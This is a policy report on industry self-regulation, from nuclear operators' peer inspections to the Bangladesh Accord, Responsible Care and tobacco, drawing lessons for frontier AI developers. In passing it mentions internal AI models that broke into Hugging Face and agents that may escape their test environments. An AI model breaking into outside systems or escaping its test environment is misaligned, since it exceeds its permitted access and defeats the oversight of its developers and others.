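Companies and scientists in other fields have sometimes made commitments that no participant could quietly drop once they became expensive. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Clothing brands signed a contract that let trade unions take them to arbitration. Biologists suspended some of their own experiments, and video game companies agreed to put age ratings on their products. Each arrangement achieved at least part of what its founders wanted, though some required large sacrifices and others trivial ones.

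### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and told the nuclear industry to set and police its own. That December, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Nuclear operators were afraid of each other's accidents. Walter McCarthy, chief executive of Detroit Edison, told the heads of other utilities that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Rees used the same idea for the title of his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain that the fear was realistic because there are other ways to generate electricity, so the public can demand the closure of every nuclear plant after one accident. The operators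 also shared legal risks. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all of them contribute if the claims from an accident exceed the owner's insurance. The commentator Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact".

The utilities were therefore much like the companies in the five-company example that would gain from a joint delay. A precaution too expensive for one utility to take alone could be worth the cost if a rule required all of them to take it, and each utility had reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country.

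### Inspections, grades and premiums

INPO's standards go beyond what the law requires, and it checks them mainly through peer inspection. After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the system as a possible model for oil companies and found that a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and then took a week or two to write and review their report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and management. The plant then had to document how it would correct each problem. INPO passed useful lessons to its other members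 without naming the plant.

Utilities could let in each other's engineers more easily than most companies could. Many sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so a visiting engineer could learn few commercial secrets. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* notes that drilling companies would worry more about exposing proprietary information and about antitrust law.

INPO gives each site a grade from one (best) to five. When the oil spill commission reported, about 40 per cent of grades were ones, 40 to 50 per cent were twos and the rest were threes or fours. A five means problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no site had received that grade since the late 1980s.

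Once a year, INPO's president shows the utilities' chief executives all the grades at a private meeting. An executive whose plant gets a four has to explain why on the spot. One chief executive quoted by Rees called this "management by embarrassment" and said, "We all want to be a one". Sometimes the other executives offer to lend a struggling plant some of their own staff.

INPO originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found the language so tactful that it was evasive, because chief executives were nervous about how a blunt report might affect them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, said this made discussions more candid. But people who live near a plant with a grade of four have no way to learn its grade.

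Utilities also pay less to insure sites with top grades. They insure their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together. INPO now gives the insurer copies of its evaluations, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover. As of the NRC's report, none had tried.

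Basing nuclear plants' insurance premiums on INPO's inspections solves two problems that make insurance a weak incentive for AI companies. The inspectors can judge a plant's safety well enough for an insurer to set a premium, and the premium gives each utility its own financial reason to do what benefits the whole industry.

### The regulator behind INPO

INPO can suspend a member, but it can't close a plant as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can. The NRC is also much larger, with about 4,000 employees and a budget of $1bn, according to Taylor and Wolak. INPO now has about 375 staff, including those on loan, and an operating budget of about $110m.

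INPO and the NRC worked together at Peach Bottom, a plant belonging to Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The company's managers resisted despite further inspections, meetings and a stern letter from INPO's president. The NRC, alarmed by the same problems, ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel of industry experts condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The new managers carried out INPO's reforms.

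INPO earned its reputation at Peach Bottom, where it helped remove the company's leadership, which few industry bodies can do. But it had pressed the company for more than two years without success before a public authority shut down the reactors. If INPO discovers a breach of federal rules that a utility hasn't reported, it must also make sure the NRC learns of it, so utilities can't treat INPO as a more lenient alternative to the law.

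Some critics think INPO is still too friendly to the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. INPO's founders considered appointing directors from outside the industry, but decided that executives would not respect such a board. Outsiders now sit on an advisory council instead.

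### How much of the improvement did INPO cause?

American reactors became much more reliable. Their average capacity factor (output as a share of what they could produce at full power all year) rose from under 50 per cent in the early 1970s to almost 91 per cent in 2010. Emergency shutdowns also became rarer, and the country has had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since.

A high capacity factor is imperfect evidence of safety, because a plant that keeps running when it should stop also has a high one. Taylor and Wolak note that a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run, while electricity usually sold for $50 to $60 but reached $3,000 in Texas in the summer of 2011. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns nearly $3m an hour above its running costs, instead of about $40,000, so its owner would be tempted to put off a repair. Unplanned shutdowns are a better measure,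 since they usually begin with something going wrong.

The creation of INPO was also only one of several changes. The NRC tightened its own supervision after 1979. The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by the time Taylor and Wolak wrote, which put more plants under experienced operators. Some state regulators began to reward high output, and new wholesale markets made every hour offline more expensive. Most of the rise in capacity factors since 1980 came in the 1990s, when several of these changes were under way.

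Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested the effect of markets by comparing reactors that utilities sold to independent producers with reactors they kept. Safety improved at the sold reactors after the sales and the end of price regulation. INPO membership can't explain the difference, because the operators of both groups were members. However, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects several problems with the data and methods in this line of research and finds a much smaller effect, which is statistically insignificant when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. Nobody can make the same comparison for INPO, because every American nuclear operator joined.

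Taylor and Wolak also cite research showing that the risk of unplanned outages fell most at plants with the worst records before 1979. Pressure from other chief executives could explain this, but so could NRC inspectors focusing on bad plants. INPO probably contributed, and Peach Bottom shows how it could have, but the data aren't enough to separate its effect from the regulator's.

Safety also saved nuclear plants money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10m (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026). So although INPO is the standard example of collective restraint, some of its work was teaching companies to do what was already in their financial interest.

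New companies are less convinced. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had explained how it would oversee small commercial reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC planned fewer inspections, partly because its chair, Ho Nieh, considers the industry's safety culture extremely robust. If that culture depends on the regulator, as the Peach Bottom case suggests, fewer inspections could weaken it.

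AI developers are also hostages of each other. There are only a few at the frontier, and the nonprofits that sued in November asked the court to stop five of them at once. But no American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, so if an AI version of INPO found a case like Peach Bottom, it could only ask the company to stop. The hostage effect may also weaken with time. Taylor and Wolak think banks have less reason to police each other because people see finance as too essential to shut down. If hospitals and armies come to depend on AI that much, an accident at one company will threaten the others less.

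### Biologists and recombinant DNA

Biologists managed a short pause without any regulator. In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to join DNA from different sources in a test tube, producing recombinant DNA. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the subsequent fear that a strain of *E. coli* with added genes might conceivably spread cancer. Laboratories worked constantly with this bacterium, which lives in the human gut, and there was little data on the risk. The first people at risk were the scientists and their staff, so they had selfish as well as public-spirited reasons to be careful.

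According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called in April 1974 for scientists to suspend the most dangerous experiments and for an international conference. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to draft guidelines. *Science* published the Berg committee's letter on 26 July. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the suspension the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and records that scientists observed it universally.

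Nobody inspected laboratories to check that scientists were observing the pause. But the field was small, and a scientist who wanted credit for a forbidden experiment would have had to publish it, revealing the violation. Researchers also lost little by waiting, because the pause delayed only one type of experiment by some months and their competitors were waiting too.

The pause also had a planned end. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers to advise them and 16 journalists watching. They concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The moratorium had lasted about seven months.

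The conference led to the NIH guidelines of 1976, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia explains. These required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments and prohibited some experiments. Institutions that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow the guidelines or risk losing their grants, and local committees reviewed the work. Scientists therefore no longer had to trust their rivals to hold back out of conscience. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants for trying an experimental gene treatment on two patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary approval.

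The moratorium is strong evidence that experts can stop their work when they are worried. Most of the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years, so the moratorium is poor evidence that stopping averts disasters.

Like Berg's letter, the July 2026 letter from AI employees came from the people closest to the technology and asked for time to understand it, but it did not ask for an immediate pause, as Berg's committee had. The NIH could make a voluntary code mandatory because so many biologists needed its grants. Frontier AI developers have no such common funder, since they get their money from investors and customers. Their closest counterparts in the 1970s were private biotechnology companies such as Genentech, founded in 1976. If these companies took no NIH money, the agency could only invite them to comply.

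### Clothing brands after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 garment workers. A fire at another factory had killed 112 people five months earlier (Claims Journal, *Inspections on Track for 1,500 Bangladesh Factories*, 2014).

Western brands already paid for safety audits. The Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group, says that virtually every disaster with mass deaths in Bangladesh's garment industry, including Rana Plaza, happened in a factory that industry auditors had repeatedly inspected. It blames the brands' demands for low prices and fast delivery, which rewarded factories for ignoring the standards the auditors were supposed to check.

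A clothing brand that audits its own suppliers chooses the auditor, keeps the report and decides what to do about any problems found. If factory repairs would make shirts more expensive, the brand can keep buying without them, and the workers have no right to object.

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a contract that brands signed in May 2013 with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. The brands had to make their suppliers accept independent inspections. They also had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to carry them out. The Accord published the inspection reports. If a brand broke its obligations, the unions could take it to arbitration, in which a private tribunal hears the dispute and courts can enforce its decision.

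The unions used this power in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3m, mostly for repairs. Anthropic, by contrast, could withdraw its promise to pause by publishing a new version of its policy, and nobody outside the company had a contract to enforce.

The inspections were also more serious than an ordinary audit. In early 2014 the Accord had 38 teams of foreign fire, electrical and structural engineers working with Bangladeshi colleagues. In the first 800 factory inspections they found 14 buildings unfit to work in, according to ISHN's *Bangladesh Accord has completed 800 inspections*. For those buildings, the Accord pressed for quick repairs and for owners to keep paying wages during them. Otherwise workers would have had good reason to hide the danger from inspectors.

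The Accord led to many repairs, but progress varied between factories. FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* reports that by November 2017 factories had fixed 80 per cent of the problems across more than 1,600 sites. At least 90 per cent had been fixed at 665 factories, but only 120 factories had fixed every problem found in their first inspections. The Maquila Solidarity Network counted more than 80,000 safety renovations.

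Factories did the cheap work first, and almost 95 per cent of them had removed lockable gates, which can trap workers in a fire. But Hepburn found that about half of the structural problems had not been fixed as the June 2018 deadline approached, and many of these repairs were more than two years late. Strengthening a building's columns costs far more than removing a gate, and the factory owners who had to arrange the work were not parties to the contract. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) also criticises the delays, but attributes dramatic gains in building safety largely to the Accord, which placed obligations on brands that voluntary schemes did not.

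Later events offer a rough test of whether the legal obligation mattered. Under pressure from the government and courts of Bangladesh, the Accord handed its local work to the RMG Sustainability Council on 1 June 2020. The Daily Star later reported that more than 70 factories had completed less than half of their repairs. Unions blamed the council's lack of legal force, while the council and people in the industry blamed the pandemic. The handover and the pandemic happened in the same year, so we can't tell from the delays who was right. The brands and unions evidently still wanted a contract, because in 2023 they signed another binding agreement for Bangladesh, which the council carries out. More than 200 companies now belong to the wider agreement that also covers Pakistan, according to the International Accord's *Accord Signatory Monitoring Report Bangladesh Safety Agreement April 2024*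 (2024).

AI companies are in much the same position as the clothing brands before 2013. They choose many of their own safety tests, decide how much to publish, and face commercial pressure to release the product anyway. The garment workers, however, had unions that could sign a contract on their behalf and sue under it. An AI accident could harm almost anyone, and no organisation represents everyone. As a partial substitute, a developer could sign a contract with an insurer, a group of large customers or a safety organisation, agreeing to delay any model that failed an independent test and to pay damages if it didn't. The contract would need to define failure precisely, which is harder for an AI model than for a building.

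### Video games and the undercover shoppers

The American video game industry regulated itself because Congress was threatening to regulate it. In December 1993, as senators held a hearing on violent games, a coalition of more than 100 companies promised voluntary ratings to head off a compulsory federal system (Los Angeles Times, 1993). Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill in February 1994 anyway. He later agreed to drop it once the industry's ratings were in place, according to Supermarket News' *Rating System Gets 2 Senators' Votes*. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) began work that September.

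The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) gives each game an age category, such as M (Mature) for people aged 17 and over. Shops then decide whether to refuse a sale to a child. The ESRB can penalise publishers who conceal content from it, and publishers lose sales when shops refuse to stock a game because of its rating. In 2005, after players found hidden sexual scenes in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, the board changed the game's rating to Adults Only, and major retailers stopped selling that version.

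The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, checked shops by sending children aged 13 to 16 to try to buy M-rated games without a parent.

| Survey | Children able to buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005 | 42% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2013 | 13% |

By 2013, shops were enforcing game ratings better than cinemas were enforcing film ratings. Of the young shoppers the FTC sent to test cinemas, 24 per cent bought tickets to R-rated films.

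Six years after the ESRB opened, its ratings were informing parents but, as the first figure in the table shows, hardly stopping children from buying games rated for older players. The Entertainment Merchants Association, the retailers' trade body, admits in its *FTC Survey* that the industry was "unpleasantly surprised" by the results in 2000. Sales to children then fell in survey after survey, although the FTC could not punish a shop for selling a game to a 15-year-old. In 2005 children were able to buy the games at 35 per cent of national sellers, compared with 63 per cent of regional or local ones. Regular public measurement by an outside body probably explains much of the fall in sales, though some retailers may also have been worried about new laws.

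Digital Trends pointed out that the surveys covered physical shops but not downloads. They also measured sales rather than harm, and a child turned away by a shop could borrow the game from a friend. The law the industry feared might not have survived in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to children because it violated free speech.

The stakes were tiny compared with those of a reactor or a factory building. A failure let a teenager play a game meant for someone a little older, and enforcement lost a shop the sale unless the child's parent bought the game instead.

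Outsiders can test a released AI model in the same way, by posing as ordinary users. Each year, an agency could ask every public model for help with the same hundred computer crimes and publish how often each one refused. Companies would probably improve, as the game retailers did, because they lose little by refusing an obvious criminal. But undercover users can't test the internal models that broke into Hugging Face. A developer that holds back a model for six months may also lose its place at the frontier, a much larger loss than the price of a game that a retailer gave up.

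## When has industry self-regulation failed, and why?

The reputation of each American chemical company also depended on the conduct of the others. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The companies responded with a joint programme called Responsible Care. Economists can measure its effects unusually well because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government.

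### What Responsible Care required

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted an environmental code called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Nash found that trade associations impose such codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Anthropic's plan for AI that speeds up research has a similar weakness, since it lists work to do but sets no level of safety to reach.

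Each chemical company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form, which nobody outside the company had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

### Did members pollute less?

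King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 members in their sample in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these owned about a third of the plants. The authors weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that requires emergency action under federal law. That is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its size and type:

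relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and line of business

Members started out dirtier than similar companies outside the programme, and they improved more slowly. A stricter test, which in effect compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left, found no significant difference. But few companies joined or left during those years, so the test could have missed a real difference.

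The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period, so the association could have pointed to a large fall in pollution. Only a comparison with non-members would have shown that its programme probably didn't cause the fall. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002).

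Comparing members with non-members can be misleading, because companies choose whether to join. If those with the most stubborn pollution joined to get help, they might improve slowly even though the programme was helping them. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, explains a way around this. Suppose Dow Chemical is under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, but the pressure has no direct effect on Dow's plant in Louisiana. The researchers can therefore use the New Jersey pressure to predict whether the Louisiana plant's owner is a member, without relying on anything about the Louisiana plant. The method would go wrong if Dow applied what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, but that would make membership look better than it was.

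Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, applied this approach to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants fell by an average of 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals more than three and a half years of average decline. The size of the effect is uncertain, because in their working paper, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, they mostly found no difference, though some versions of the analysis showed a 7 to 9 per cent increase in toxic air pollution. In neither paper did they find that membership reduced pollution on average.

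### Fewer accidents, but no gain from certification

Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A different statistical method put the effect at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that would save $180m a year.

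A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If so, the programme helped companies do what was already in their interest, as INPO did when it taught utilities to avoid expensive shutdowns, but failed where companies had to spend money mainly for other people's benefit. AI developers have a similar reason to cooperate on protecting their model weights, which are valuable property, before protecting outsiders.

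The association responded to criticism by replacing its codes with a standard management system, and from 2005 it required members to have outside certification. Andrew King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped the programme achieve its promise. But a later study of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), found that certification had no discernible effect on members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), a study of 1,136 plants, found no significant effect on accidents either.

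These results don't rule out a small benefit from certification, but many people, including King and Lenox, had hoped that outside checks would fix the programme. The checks may have disappointed because certifiers examined how companies managed pollution rather than how much they emitted. A company can document a leak thoroughly and still not repair it. Similarly, an AI auditor who confirms that a developer has a safety committee and a testing policy hasn't established that its systems are safe.

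### Joining for the reputation alone

A safety programme can attract companies that do not intend to become safer. Bad companies may join to hide among good ones, which economists call adverse selection. Companies may also reduce their efforts once membership protects them, which is called moral hazard. King and Lenox describe membership as a smokescreen that makes all companies look alike. After an accident, a member could also cite its membership in court as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

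Suppose a year's membership costs a company $0.5m in fees and improves its reputation by an amount worth $5m. Meeting the standards would cost a clean company $2m and a dirty one $8m. If nobody checks, each company does best by joining and spending nothing on the standards, for a gain of $4.5m.

Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and that a company they catch loses the $5m benefit and pays a fine F. All figures are in millions of dollars:

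joining and complying = 5 − 0.5 − cost of meeting the standards

joining and cheating = 5(1 − q) − 0.5 − qF

With no fine, the clean company complies if q is above 40 per cent, but the dirty company stays out only if q is above 90 per cent. Between those thresholds, clean companies comply while dirty ones join and cheat. A fine of $5m lowers the thresholds to 20 per cent for the clean company and 45 per cent for the dirty one. Expulsion alone is therefore a weak penalty, because a cheating company loses only its unearned reputation.

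The evidence from Responsible Care fits moral hazard better than adverse selection. Dirtier companies were overrepresented among members, but most members already belonged to the association when it adopted the programme. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join afterwards, or that clean ones left to avoid being associated with them.

A few companies that free ride can also undermine a programme that most members support. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry instead of the company responsible. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, concludes that most companies' willingness to comply may ultimately depend on someone enforcing the code against the minority that free ride.

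### Tobacco's promise of research

An industry can sometimes protect its reputation without reducing the harm it causes. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can help its members by changing what people believe about them, whereas a fishing community can't save its catch by improving public opinion of fishing. American cigarette companies worked to change public beliefs in this way for decades.

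Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1953 researchers reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused skin tumours in mice. Cigarette sales began to fall. In December 1953, the heads of most of the leading companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954, their companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It described people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". The companies said they believed their products were not injurious, and promised to pay for research into tobacco and health.

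Tobacco companies funded research through the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, which gave grants to respected scientists for more than four decades. But much of the work concerned the general biology of cancer and other diseases rather than the effects of cigarettes. Meanwhile, the companies cited the need for more research as a reason to think it was still an open question whether smoking caused disease. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, in a scheme that began when they met in 1953.

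The number of cigarettes smoked per American adult fell in 1953 and 1954, then rose to a peak in 1963. Advertising and the new filter cigarettes probably contributed to the recovery, so nobody can say how many sales the Frank Statement saved. But it gave the companies an answer when people asked what they were doing about cancer. Congress did not require a warning on cigarette packets until 1965.

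The Frank Statement did not oblige any tobacco company to change or withdraw a cigarette, whatever the scientists discovered. The companies easily acted together because delay suited all of them. American carmakers also ran a joint programme on pollution-control equipment, and the Justice Department later accused them of using the programme to delay the equipment.

Unlike the leaders of the cigarette companies, several leaders of AI companies say publicly that their products could be extremely dangerous. But a company can delay regulation by admitting a danger and asking for more time to study it, just as it can by denying it. A joint AI research programme would be more credible if independent scientists chose the questions and the companies said in advance which findings would make them stop.

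### Investment banks and voluntary supervision

From 2004 to 2008, the largest American investment banks accepted supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the law did not require. Because the SEC is a public agency, this was not strictly self-regulation, but it is a useful test of what a government can do when companies are free to leave.

The banks had two reasons to join the SEC's programme. It let them avoid European Union oversight of their European operations, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*, a legal blog post. It also exempted their brokerage firms from the SEC's standard rule on capital, the owners' money that absorbs a firm's losses, and let them calculate it by an alternative method. In return, the parent company agreed to let the SEC supervise its whole group, including businesses that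 no agency otherwise regulated, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008).

Under the old rules, a brokerage firm had to either keep its debts below 15 times its net capital or hold a minimum amount of net capital based largely on what its customers owed. The new programme set no limit on leverage, the ratio of a firm's debts to its capital. A firm that borrows $15 for every $1 of its own has $16 of assets, so it loses all its capital if their value falls by 6.25 per cent. If it borrows $30 for every $1, a fall of about 3.2 per cent is enough.

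Bear Stearns, one of the five banks that the SEC directly supervised under the programme, had borrowed heavily and owned many mortgage securities. It nearly went bankrupt in March 2008 and sold itself to JPMorgan Chase with the government's help. The Inspector General found that it had complied with the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. SEC staff had known about its leverage, its growing concentration in mortgages and its understaffed risk management, but had not made it reduce those risks. The SEC had also approved Bear Stearns for the programme before finishing its inspection. The Inspector General did not claim that better supervision would have saved the bank.

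The banks could withdraw because Congress had not given any agency specific authority over the parent companies of large investment banks, so the SEC's power over them came only from their consent. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), SEC chairman Christopher Cox said that this freedom to leave weakened the programme, and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work".

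Cox had an incentive to blame the law instead of his own staff. A bank that left the SEC's program would have lost its exemption from the capital rule and faced European oversight again, so the SEC had leverage and its staff could have pushed Bear Stearns harder. But a supervisor who can only bargain has to worry about asking for too much, especially if the bank's profits depend on the risk the supervisor wants to reduce.

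The programme ended because it had no investment banks left. Lehman Brothers announced its bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. On 21 September the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies, which it supervises by law. Cox closed the programme five days later.

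### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

The oil industry's government regulator had legal authority but took many of its rules from the industry. On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and started the largest oil spill in American waters. The presidential commission that admired INPO also examined the oil industry's nearest equivalent, the American Petroleum Institute (API), in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report.

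The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards, and the Interior Department often adopted them as regulations. But the institute was also the industry's main lobbyist, and it regularly opposed safety rules that would have cost its members money. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. The regulator's rules were therefore also weak. When BP drilled the Macondo well, there were no meaningful federal rules on testing the cement that sealed it, or on the pressure test that should have revealed the leak.

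The API also spent years persuading the government not to require every offshore company to have a complete safety management system. The United Kingdom had adopted this approach after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and many companies in the Gulf already followed it on their North Sea rigs. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters. The commission thought the gap reflected differences in safety culture and regulation, though weather, depth or equipment might explain some of it.

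INPO inspected its members while another body lobbied for them, so it never had to choose between the two roles. The US Navy separates roles in a similar way within one organisation. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy created the SUBSAFE programme. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved, while a separate safety authority enforces the rules. The Navy lost a submarine to non-combat causes about once every three years between 1915 and 1963, but had lost none with SUBSAFE certification by the time of the commission's report.

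Oil companies also measured the wrong kind of safety. BP reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. But it concentrated on accidents to individual workers, such as falls and sprains, and neglected the maintenance and design that prevent explosions. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reporting that its chatbot gives fewer offensive answers while focusing less on whether its agents can escape their test environments.

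One oil company did reform without waiting for the others. Exxon introduced a strict safety system in 1992, three years after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The company spent about $2.1bn on the clean-up and agreed to pay over $1bn more in legal settlements, although the government forgave $125m of this. The commission called Exxon's reported safety improvements impressive. Exxon's experience supports the view of restraint as individual prudence, but not all of its rivals learned the same lesson from the accident.

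In the months after the Macondo blowout, the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for every company. Each operator's ability to drill had always depended on the safety of the others, but the operators had not acted accordingly.

### Comparing the cases

The table scores these cases, and the more successful ones, on five features that might make self-regulation work. A score of 2 means the feature is strong, 1 means it is partial, and 0 means it is weak or absent. For membership, 2 means ten or fewer members, 1 means dozens, and 0 means a hundred or more, because larger groups usually find it harder to cooperate.

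| Case | Shared reputation | Number of members | Inspection | Sanctions | Government backstop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | 2 | Dozens (1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | More reliable plants |
| Clothing brands in Bangladesh | 2 | About 200 (0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | Most repairs made, many of them late |
| Video games | 1 | Over 100 (0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | Far fewer sales to children |
| Biologists' moratorium | 1 | Over 100 (0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Scientists observed it for seven months |
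| Responsible Care before 2005 | 2 | 130 to 180 (0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Probably fewer accidents, but no less pollution |
| Tobacco | 2 | Under ten (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Delay |
| Investment banks | 1 | Seven (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Collapse of the programme |
| Offshore drilling | 1 | Hundreds (0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Weak standards |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | 1 | Under ten (2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | Undecided |

The clothing brands get 1 for government backstop because courts could enforce the arbitrators' decisions, although no regulator backed the inspections. Responsible Care gets 1 because the government enforced pollution laws but not the industry's own codes. The banks get 1 for sanctions because the SEC could have taken away their capital exemption.

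The cigarette companies and investment banks formed the smallest groups and produced two of the worst results, so having few members clearly isn't enough to make self-regulation work. A small group can agree more easily, but it may agree on something that harms everyone else. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to start a programme, but they can often satisfy the public just by announcing one, so it doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures either.

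Inspection and sanctions make the clearest difference. The nuclear operators and clothing brands took on expensive obligations, and both had serious inspections with consequences for failure. The game retailers faced only modest sanctions, but they gave up much less.

The biologists are an exception because they paused their research without inspectors or penalties, but they gave up little, and only briefly. How much a group gives up by restraining itself therefore matters as much as the features in the table. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because tobacco's total would be twice the biologists'.

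In his article for Tuck School of Business, King also lists pressure from government or campaign groups, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules as features of more effective programmes. These are all plausible, though the experience with certification suggests that impartial inspectors should also measure results. Inspectors also need to be independent of the companies' schedules. The oil spill commission praised American aviation, in which engineers employed by manufacturers could approve technical data for the regulator. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators blamed the crashes partly on the regulator's decision to delegate too much to Boeing.

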